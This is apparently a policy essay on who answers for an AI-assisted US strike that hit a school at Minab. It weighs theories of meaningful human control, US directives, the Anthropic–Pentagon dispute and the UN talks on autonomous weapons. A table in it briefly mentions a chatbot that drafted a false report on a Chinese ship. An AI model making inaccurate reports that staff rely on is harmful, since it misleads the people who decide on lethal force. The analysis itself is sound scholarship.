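An analyst, an intelligence agency, planners, senior officers and a crew all contributed to the error at Minab, and each contribution may have looked tolerable on its own. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) warns that responsibility in such cases tends to fall on the final operator, who may have lacked the time and information to challenge the recommendation.

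The crew is unlikely to be criminally liable. Rona notes that a subordinate is liable for following an order only if he knew it was unlawful or it was manifestly unlawful, and an order to hit coordinates in a naval compound meets neither condition. Military lawyers who reviewed the target would have a similar defence if they had only the old description.

The doctrine of command responsibility, which seems a natural fit for senior officers, makes commanders answer for crimes that their subordinates committed. Just Security says that a commander must have known of a violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, but holds military commanders to the lower standard of what they "should have known". Even under that standard, there may be no crime for a commander to answer for if every subordinate was merely careless.

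Just Security describes dereliction of duty as the more realistic charge. Under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, a prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently or deliberately failed to perform it. The prosecutor would not have to prove intent to hit a school, but would have to tie the failure to a particular person. That is difficult when nobody can say whether the intelligence agency or the command was supposed to update the entry. According to Just Security, the charge also applies only to service members, so it would not cover civilian analysts, political leaders or the companies that supply the software.

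For example, after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal advised against holding the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. The United States apologised and paid China $28 million for the damage and another $4.5 million for the dead and injured.

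State responsibility suits an error shared among several people better than individual responsibility does. The analyst, the agency and the commanders all act for the same state, so nobody has to find one person whose fault was great enough. A tribunal could treat the 2019 note as information that the United States possessed, even if no commander had read it. Kumar writes that a state responsible for a violation owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. The Pentagon has made voluntary payments after other strikes without admitting wrongdoing, and those payments don't meet that standard.

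Enforcement is weak in both cases. Rona argues that the International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran is a member, and he considers any criminal or state accountability unlikely. He adds that a later American administration could still prosecute under the War Crimes Act, which sets no time limit for crimes that caused death, and that some other countries could try suspects who travel there. Any such case would need evidence of who saw which warning and when. Boothby argues that the law already obliges the United States to investigate independently and to publish the findings and reasoning as far as security allows.

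## What makes human control meaningful

A commander can be legally responsible for a strike despite having had little influence over which building it hit. "Meaningful human control" is the proposed standard for preventing this by requiring that people have enough information, time and power over a use of force to answer for it. Most people who use the phrase agree that a signature alone isn't enough, but they disagree about whether someone has to exercise control just before each strike or can do so earlier by setting limits and checking the data.

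### From a campaign phrase to a common term

According to Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Richard Moyes coined the phrase "meaningful human control" while calling on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. Moyes is managing partner of Article 36, a British non-profit group that works on weapons. The group's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats, gives the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, and so is in the loop but controls nothing. The phrase was therefore a criticism of empty approvals from the start, although most of the later debate concerned weapons that need no approval.

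*Key elements of meaningful human control* (Article 36, 2016) treats "meaningful" as a placeholder. "Appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states agree on what the control must consist of. The phrase has since spread to medicine and driverless cars, but it keeps some of its association with the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, whose supporters coined it, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2015). Wood suggests that some states came to see the phrase as too political, which would explain why the UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control". "Meaningful human control" also has support within the military. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should adopt it.

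People also want human control for different reasons. According to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), some want a person who can be held responsible, some want the system to carry out the commander's intent, and others think only people can apply rules written for people. A signature on a list of targets provides a responsible person, at least formally, but may do nothing to achieve the other two aims.

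Meaningful control also depends on what the person must control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists the weapon system, its critical functions and individual attacks as possible objects of control. Article 36 chose individual attacks because the law of war requires a judgement about each one. It worried that autonomous weapons would broaden the meaning of "an attack" until one human decision covered a whole operation. Decision-support software could have the same effect without any autonomous weapon. A commander who approves strikes on 300 buildings with one signature has made one decision, unless someone with authority considered each building separately.

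Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, apply the standard of meaningful human control directly to decision-support systems. They argue that the formal right to reject a recommendation doesn't amount to control if the reviewer lacks the time or understanding to use it.

### Control as a list of conditions

The most common way to define meaningful human control is to list what the person needs. Article 36 lists four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the technology and the surroundings; timely judgement, with a chance to intervene; and accountability. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar set in earlier definitions, with more weight on training and on giving the operator enough time to understand what the system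 reports. Under these lists, someone reviewing a target mainly needs information, time, understanding and the power to refuse.

Article 36 presents these as matters of degree and doesn't say how much of each is enough. But it makes one quite demanding requirement, that knowledge of the aim, the technology and the surroundings, which may come from many people, be combined at some point so that somebody can make an informed judgement. Before the Minab strike, the analyst who noticed the school knew about the surroundings and the commanders knew the aim, but as far as outsiders can tell, that knowledge was never combined.

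Amoroso and colleagues add to the time condition by distinguishing inherent time shortages from those a military creates. Time is inherently short when, for example, a nuclear missile will land in under 30 minutes. A military creates the shortage when it makes people keep up with the software. They put the alleged Israeli practice in Gaza in the second category, citing an unnamed source who said that staff felt judged by how many targets they generated.

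Even when time is inherently short, faster software may help less than it seems to. Amoroso and colleagues point out that staff must spend some of the minutes it saves checking whether the warning is real, which could use up all of them.

### Tracking and tracing

A list of conditions describes what reviewers have available, but a well-equipped reviewer can still miss an error. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked instead at how the whole system behaves. They adapted a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of going outdoors may see an excellent reason to help a stranger in the street and still be unable to go. Their decision-making doesn't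 respond to that reason, so they lack the kind of control that moral responsibility requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the "process" to include software, interfaces and other people.

Their first condition, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. They explain this by asking what would happen if the facts were different. For a target review, the test has two parts:

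- If the building were a school, the review would stop the strike.
- If the building were a munitions store, the review would let the strike go ahead.

An accurate record doesn't show that decisions track the facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very accurately but turned out to be detecting snow in the background. Human review can have the same defect. If 950 of 1,000 proposed targets are correct, an officer who approves all of them without looking will be right 95 percent of the time, even though the approvals don't depend on the facts about any target.

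It can be hard to say which reasons the system should respond to. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can respond perfectly to immediate reasons but not to the more distant ones behind them. At Minab, the missiles hit a listed building, as the immediate instruction required. The more distant reason was presumably to weaken the Guard's navy, and killing schoolchildren did not serve that purpose.

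*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) raises a further difficulty, that reasons don't always single out one best action. A commander may have equally good reasons to strike either of two warehouses. If software ranks one first, it settles a choice that the commander's reasons left open, and it isn't clear whether that counts as a loss of control.

The second condition, tracing, requires the outcome to lead back to at least one person who can understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be the last one to act. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive.

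In one of their cases, nobody meets this tracing condition. The programmers know the system's limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs but overestimate the system. The reported situation with Maven looks rather like this. Palantir said it wasn't responsible for identifying faulty intelligence, while people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag it.

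### Three approvals compared

Suppose three officers each approve a strike on a building. The first signs after 20 seconds. The second spends a day on the target folder, but everything in it comes from one outdated database entry. The third has a recent image and an independent source, understands what the software can miss, and can stop the strike.

| Approval | List of conditions | Tracking | Tracing |
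|---|---|---|---|
| 20-second signature | Fails on time and information | Depends on the earlier checks | Fails for the signer, but may hold for whoever set the pace |
| Day-long review of a false file | Fails only on the accuracy of the information | Fails | Depends on who knew the data might be old |
| Informed review with power to stop | Passes | Passes, if the officer would recognise a school | Passes |

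The accounts disagree most about the 20-second signature. Article 36's list puts the officer who signs in the same position as the person pressing the fire button. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to respond to the reasons of people other than its operator. If analysts had carefully verified every building that week, a school would have been removed from the target list before it reached the officer, and the system as a whole could be under human control. The signature would then be harmless but add almost nothing, and a force that called it the safeguard would be crediting the officer for the analysts' work. The signature also wouldn't help if families had moved into a building since the analysts checked it.

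The day-long review is more worrying because the officer can't tell it apart from the informed one. An inspector who asked only about time, training and authority would pass both. Article 36 requires accurate information, but an inspector can confirm accuracy only by comparing the folder with information from outside it. The tracking condition leads directly to that comparison, because applying it means working out how the review would have turned out if the entry had been false.

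Wood would probably describe this case differently. In his example, a thermostat lowers the temperature in his office on a day when a colleague with a medical condition is visiting. The thermostat doesn't respond to the colleague's needs, but Wood says it is still under his control and that he is at fault for forgetting to change it. By the same reasoning, the planners controlled a missile that flew to the coordinates they had chosen, and they failed in their duty to check the coordinates. This description seems more natural for deciding whom to blame. But tracking is more useful for designing a review, because it exposes a process that can't catch a false entry even when nobody has been careless.

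An informed review can still end in a crime. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. An officer who recognised the school and approved the strike anyway would likewise have full control and full responsibility.

### The moral crumple zone

A signature always provides a name, so tracing can appear to have succeeded when it hasn't. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human may then take the blame for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. The term compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

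Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and two weeks later a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the blocked pipe that set off the accident but kept the reactor running.

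The 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona is a closer parallel to a late check, because a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Yet within days the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver may well have been careless, since she was looking down just before the crash. But Elish argues that people are bad at sitting idle and then taking over at the last moment, so the job was badly designed.

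These cases illustrate the idea but don't show how common it is. Elish discusses an exception, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its manufacturer took the blame. The technicians couldn't have known that anything was wrong, and investigators had months to find the software fault before the story became public. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which the operator could apparently have intervened.

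On that reasoning, a missile crew given only coordinates is fairly safe from blame, as the aircrew was after the Belgrade embassy bombing. The officer who approved the target is more exposed, because that officer appears to have had a chance to refuse. No individual has publicly taken the blame for Minab, so it isn't yet an example of this. But the early verdict of "human error" fits Elish's observation that people usually use the phrase for mistakes by operators, not by designers such as those who left the databases unconnected.

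Amoroso and colleagues describe an incentive that seems to conflict with Elish's argument. A reviewer who overrides the software expects personal blame if the override goes wrong, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. If Elish is right, the second reviewer will be blamed anyway. Both could be right, because most bad approvals may never come to light, but the rare one that becomes a scandal can still end the career of whoever approved it.

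### What final approval is worth

Some writers think a human decision close to the moment of each attack is indispensable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute this view to Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, among others. Much of the argument for it comes from Article 36, which points out that information about a target goes out of date, so somebody has to judge it while it is still accurate. Amoroso and colleagues note that people can also catch some mistakes that a machine would make but a person would not. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, adds the moral reason that any decision to use force should be made with great care and respect for human life. These are good reasons to have a well-informed final decision-maker, but they don't show that the final decision can make up for poor checks earlier on.

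In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that human approval can do harm by making a bad process look legitimate. The public accepts a strike more readily if it believes that someone took care to spare civilians, and human approval suggests that someone did. But Villar writes that when software has already turned raw data into a target profile, the officer who approves it lacks the context to judge whether the target is lawful. She does not object to software that displays information and leaves people to identify targets.

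Villar's account describes the 20-second signature well, but she goes too far in saying that generating profiles prevents informed judgement. A reviewer who has the time and access to open the images behind a profile can recover much of the context. She also doesn't show that armies adopted these systems to gain legitimacy, and speed is enough to explain why they did. Her warning holds even if nobody intended this effect, because a government that can say "a human approved it" is under less pressure to explain what the human knew.

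Others would spread control over the whole life of a system. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) treats it as a property of people and technology together, across design, training, deployment and review. Wood makes a strong case for control exercised before use. He argues that people can control even a weapon they can't recall if they choose the place, time and kinds of target narrowly enough that it carries out their will. Requiring a human to supervise each attack as it happens would, he says, in effect ban such weapons. Hepworth and colleagues would replace "control" with "command", in which a commander sets the aim and the limits and the machine works out the rest, as a trusted subordinate would. One of their reasons is that an enemy can jam the link that direct control depends on.

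This view suits planned strikes on buildings, where people can establish most of the important facts early. Its weakness is that when control is spread over many people, there may be no one who actually has it. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of responsibility always exists, because people decide to deploy the system. But an organisation chart can show a complete chain even if nobody in it both understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for its effects. The tracing condition therefore requires at least one person who does both.

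The opposite view is that people judging on the spot catch what no rule written beforehand could. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, writes that soldiers use behaviour and context to work out whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks AI can't do this in close ground combat, though it may be able to in open sky or at sea.

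*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how, in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still split an alliance or turn a local community against the force, and no fixed rule determines whether the strike is worth that risk.

These arguments apply unevenly to AI-assisted targeting. A commander can weigh the politics of a strike from anywhere. But Ramos's soldier can see the child, whereas an officer hundreds of miles away who approves a missile strike at the end of the process may see only a folder.

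Ramos's title refers to his own mistake. In Afghanistan in 2009, after about twenty hours of fighting, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. No AI was involved, and people also made the mistakes at Kunduz and Kabul, so anyone who defends human control has to explain why unaided human judgement deserves so much trust. Ramos answers that software should inform the decision without making it. He thinks a system that flagged contradictions in his information might have changed the outcome.

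*Crisis Governance at the Joints* does not assume that human judgement is always better than the machine's. Without that assumption, control and accuracy are separate goods, and a force might have to give up some of one to get more of the other. If software working alone struck fewer civilians than people did, insisting on human control would lead to more deaths, and its defenders would have to argue that having someone answerable justified them.

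Human error is a weaker objection to human review for most planned strikes. A reviewer who can only refuse a strike can't add a wrong target to the list, however poor their judgement, and usually does little harm by delaying a strike on a correct one. The objection is much stronger where a person can order an attack that the machine's data does not support, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

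## National rules and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Most rules and proposals on military AI concern weapons that select their own targets. They usually do not cover software that proposes strikes for a person to approve, however little that person knows. Suppose a force runs two copies of the same program. One finds a building, classifies it as a munitions store and fires a missile at it. The other finds and classifies the building in the same way, but an officer must press "approve" before the missile is fired. Diplomats have spent more than a decade on rules for the first copy, while the second is subject only to the general law of war and any policies the force has adopted for itself.

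Drawing the line there is defensible. "Decision support" covers everything from a digital map to a program that ranks targets, so a treaty on it would be hard to write, and few governments would let outsiders inspect their intelligence work to verify compliance. The law of war also applies whatever tools the staff use. But Villar argues that a decision-support system can undermine the judgement the law requires as much as an autonomous weapon can. The line also gives forces a reason to add an approval step, whether or not the step achieves anything.

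Civilian AI law does not cover military targeting systems. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The American directive

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but doesn't specify what level is appropriate. Most weapons that select and engage targets by themselves need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming attacks are exempt from that review. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

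The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find, track and rank possible targets and point them out, as long as the operator decides whether to engage. Weapons that meet this condition need no senior review, so an approval button greatly reduces the scrutiny a weapon receives.

The directive does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Maven is probably one of these, because it is separate from the missiles and guns fired on the basis of its output. The directive requires anyone who authorises the use of a semi-autonomous weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, but it sets no standard for the information that person relies on.

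The directive is now under revision. *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an adversary might manipulate the systems into killing civilians or friendly troops.

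Congress can't easily block a new version of the directive, but it should hear about one. The Secretary of Defense must report any change to Congress within 30 days, with reasons, and must also report waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon is also building a command to use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for establishing it, two months after Hegseth proposed it.

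### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 deals with decision support more directly than the directive does, but aims to speed it up. One of its priority projects is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy tells officials to field new models within 30 days of their public release and to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. It also accepts the risks of imperfectly aligned AI on the grounds that moving too slowly is riskier.

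Anthropic's contract was narrower than that. In February the Pentagon demanded that the company allow all lawful uses of Claude, but Anthropic refused to give up its two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use Claude that way, that law and policy already governed the matter, and that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court.

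The Pentagon had a reasonable point about who should decide, since voters can remove a government but not a software company. Its assurance about existing policy was weaker, because the main policy was a directive that the Pentagon could rewrite, and the president ordered a rewrite four months later. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and it tried to guard against policy changes by citing the 2023 directive by date. Its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and the company says the 2023 standards will still apply if the policy changes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the directive's definitions had also become part of the February dispute.

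But nobody has alleged that the disputed use occurred in Iran. Neither company's published terms would have barred a model from helping staff find or rank targets for an officer to approve. Claude was part of Maven when the war began on 28 February, the day after the talks broke down. Its presence there was consistent with both Anthropic's conditions and the Pentagon's. Villar objects that Anthropic's red line treats human authorisation as the central safeguard.

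Contracts are now less likely to supply limits that the directive lacks. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that no company may, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system on which US forces depend. There is a legitimate worry that a supplier might switch off a targeting tool during an operation, and this rule would prevent that. It could also delay a supplier that wanted to withdraw a faulty feature.

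### Where other governments stand

China says it favours a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to extend their own abilities by learning. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, and one that operators could stop would not meet the description. China could therefore support this ban while building most of the autonomous weapons that other governments worry about.

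Russia says that existing law is enough and that each state should decide what form human control takes. Israel also sees no need for a new treaty and argues that autonomy can help forces comply with the law by making strikes more precise.

Britain says it doesn't intend to develop weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it has opposed a binding treaty. Under its 2022 policy, that involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so Britain doesn't require a late check. The defence ministry's internal rules, published in 2024, cover AI across the department, including software that isn't part of a weapon, so they probably matter more for AI-assisted targeting than Britain's position on autonomous weapons does.

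The states that want a treaty generally favour banning autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restricting the rest. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the UN draft. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70 a year later. By the middle of the November 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. These governments disagree strongly with Russia and Israel, but their main demand also concerns weapons that act without human approval.

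### What the Geneva draft says

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research quotes the mandate. The wording let states draft rules without agreeing that the result would be a treaty. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on.

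The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still meet the definition if people set its parameters beforehand. Sari's article in Articles of War gives the example of Harpy, an Israeli munition that can circle over an area until it detects a radar. People have decided that hostile radars are lawful targets and stored their signatures, but the weapon finds the particular radar it attacks. The definition would cover Harpy but not software that recommends targets, because a person using that software selects the target.

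The group removed "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. The word matters because the definition joins the three verbs with "and", so a weapon might fall outside it if a person performs any one of the functions. A government could have an operator glance at the label on each detected vehicle, call this identification, and argue that the weapon is not autonomous. Sari would avoid this problem by dropping the word and reading "select" as including identification. He also points out that people and machines share selection and identification even in an autonomous weapon, because people build the profile that the machine matches. The choice of wording could affect weapons near the edge of the definition, but neither version would have covered Maven.

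On human control, the December text requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it:

- A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- Limits on the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of engagements
- No significant change to the mission parameters by the machine without human intervention
- Timely deactivation, a self-destruct mechanism, or both

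Nearly all of this can happen before launch. Even the last measure doesn't require anyone to watch the attack, because a self-destruct mechanism can replace a person who can call it off. The text therefore allows a late human check without requiring one. It is also unclear how much judgement a person must exercise. Sari notes that the clause on legal obligations could mean that a human must be responsible for the assessment or must carry it out. He prefers the first reading, because the second would rule out every weapon that finds its own targets. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that in September 2025 states were still debating what "context-appropriate" meant.

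Some of the draft's minor provisions would suit a decision-support system better than an autonomous weapon. Under the draft, states should reduce automation bias, provide understandable interfaces, and train people on what the system can't do. These steps are most useful when someone reviews a recommendation, but the draft applies them to weapons that act without such a review.

### The cuts in September and the conference in November

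The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister said that 128 countries had agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention has about that many members, so the figure probably includes every state that did not object.

Consensus required substantial cuts to the text. IANS summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. It found that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text. They removed the requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably, and the reference to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch found that references to explainability and traceability had also been removed. A month earlier, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental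 Experts* (2026) had called the provisions on predictability, reliability and human control essential. The final report still says that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control.

According to the same investigation, the two delegations also deleted a provision that would have required humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The December draft contains no such line, and its closest equivalent is the clause on human assessment of legal obligations. The provision may have been narrower than the missing rule on AI-assisted targeting, because the whole document concerned autonomous weapons. A weapon that needed a person to approve each target would hardly have been autonomous, so the provision may have meant a review of the target list before launch. The deletion still shows that the two governments were unwilling to accept a duty of human review,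 even in a non-binding text.

The final definition may cover more decision-support systems than its drafters expected. It includes any combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, whereas earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari argues that the new wording could include sensors and analytical software in a network simply because they might feed an autonomous weapon. States might then have to legally review that software as part of a weapon. One could go further and argue that a network is "capable" of acting alone if its approval step is a setting that staff can turn off, though a government would surely contest that reading. The chair said the change from the earlier wording did not alter the definition's meaning.

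The report omits two rules that the Red Cross wanted: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a limit restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It wanted the second because a civilian bus may carry troops in the morning and passengers in the afternoon, so information about a target can become outdated, as it can when people choose targets. But even if the rule had applied to targets that people choose, it would not necessarily have protected the school at Minab. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the law counts buildings occupied by armed forces as military by nature, and the target folder reportedly described such a building.

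Human Rights Watch criticised the report in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. The convention's Seventh Review Conference was to decide in November whether to begin them. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the fullest account of how it failed to do so, though he clearly supports a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority then supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening the proposal's main terms were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text.

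During Friday night, supporters of a binding treaty gave up much of their wording. The "protocol" became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding parts, and then the text dropped any mention of legal force. At about 2 a.m. Russia was still objecting to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 states had removed both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, names Israel as a third opponent of a binding treaty and gives 2028 as the date for work on the instrument.

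Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to make them outside the convention, as a group of governments did when they wrote the landmine ban in 1997. A treaty of that kind could be stronger because no opponent would have a veto, but it wouldn't bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined. It might still influence them, as the landmine ban has influenced some countries that never signed it. That would take years, and a treaty copied from the Geneva text would still leave out decision-support systems.

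### Declarations that cover decision support

The UN General Assembly has passed several resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023, none of them binding. The United States voted for the first, but in November 2025 it joined Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea in voting against another, which the Assembly's disarmament committee approved by 156 votes to 5. US opposition in Geneva a year later was therefore unsurprising.

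A separate resolution, passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, came closer to addressing the gap. It asked the Secretary-General for a report on military AI with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The resolution has so far led to discussion but no rules.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also cover every military use of AI. They produced a call to action in The Hague in 2023, a "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024 and a declaration in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. All three are voluntary, and support has fallen. About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul document, including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and China and the United States declined.

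The most relevant text is the United States' 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which explicitly includes decision-support systems. Governments that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and it came from an administration with different priorities.

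### Which texts would have applied in 2026

| Text | Status for US forces | False report on the Chinese ship | Minab strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding internal policy | No, a chatbot that drafts reports is not a weapon | Covers the missile and whoever authorised it, but not the accuracy of the database |
| UN expert group's text | Not binding | No | No, people chose the target |
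| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Yes | Yes, as far as staff relied on AI |
| A Coruña declaration | US did not sign | No | No |
| Pentagon's AI principles | Internal policy | Yes | Yes, for the use of Maven |

The texts with detailed requirements concern weapons, while those covering decision support are either general and voluntary or leave the details to later procedures. A treaty based on the Geneva text would have changed nothing at Minab, because the missile was aimed at a building that people had put on a target list. The law of war did apply there, since it includes a duty to verify targets.

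Software could have drawn up the list by itself without changing whether the strike was lawful, provided an officer approved it. A force can therefore automate almost everything before the approval without triggering the stricter rules.

### What the public accepts

Public opinion is roughly similar to the diplomats' views. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a seven-point scale.

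| Degree of automation | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying potential targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| Fully autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

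Support was consistently higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in all nine countries. The question described it as a defence system, which probably made it sound more acceptable than an attacking weapon, so the opposition seems robust. But the tasks also differed in other ways, so automation may not explain the whole drop in support.

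People who expected AI to benefit society were more likely to support its military uses, and this expectation was the strongest predictor the researchers measured. More hawkish people were also more supportive. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions affected views of the fully autonomous lethal system much more than views of the other five. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see military AI as dangerous but necessary.

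The survey questions didn't specify what the person making the decision knows, how long the review takes or how often the software is wrong, and respondents may well have imagined an officer who examines each target carefully. This limits how far a government could use the results to argue that the public accepts AI-assisted targeting as long as a person decides. The survey also took place before the war with Iran, so it doesn't measure reactions to the school strike or to the dispute with Anthropic. Researchers could test opinion better by describing an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds from a summary, and asking respondents whether that is closer to human control or to the autonomous weapon that people in all nine countries liked least.

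## Ways to move or strengthen the checks

Existing rules require little of decision-support software, so most of the remedies are changes that a force can make to its own procedures. Militaries usually object that such changes cause delay, so it matters how much time each one takes and whether that time falls in peacetime or on the day of a strike.

### Stopping false information early

The most direct response to Minab would be to link the databases, so that a planner who opens an entry also sees what analysts have recorded about the same place in other systems. The 2019 note would then have appeared beside the description of a naval building. Replacing the old database has taken years longer than planned, but a search that gathers every note within 50 metres of a target could probably be ready sooner. Planners would need almost no extra time to use it.

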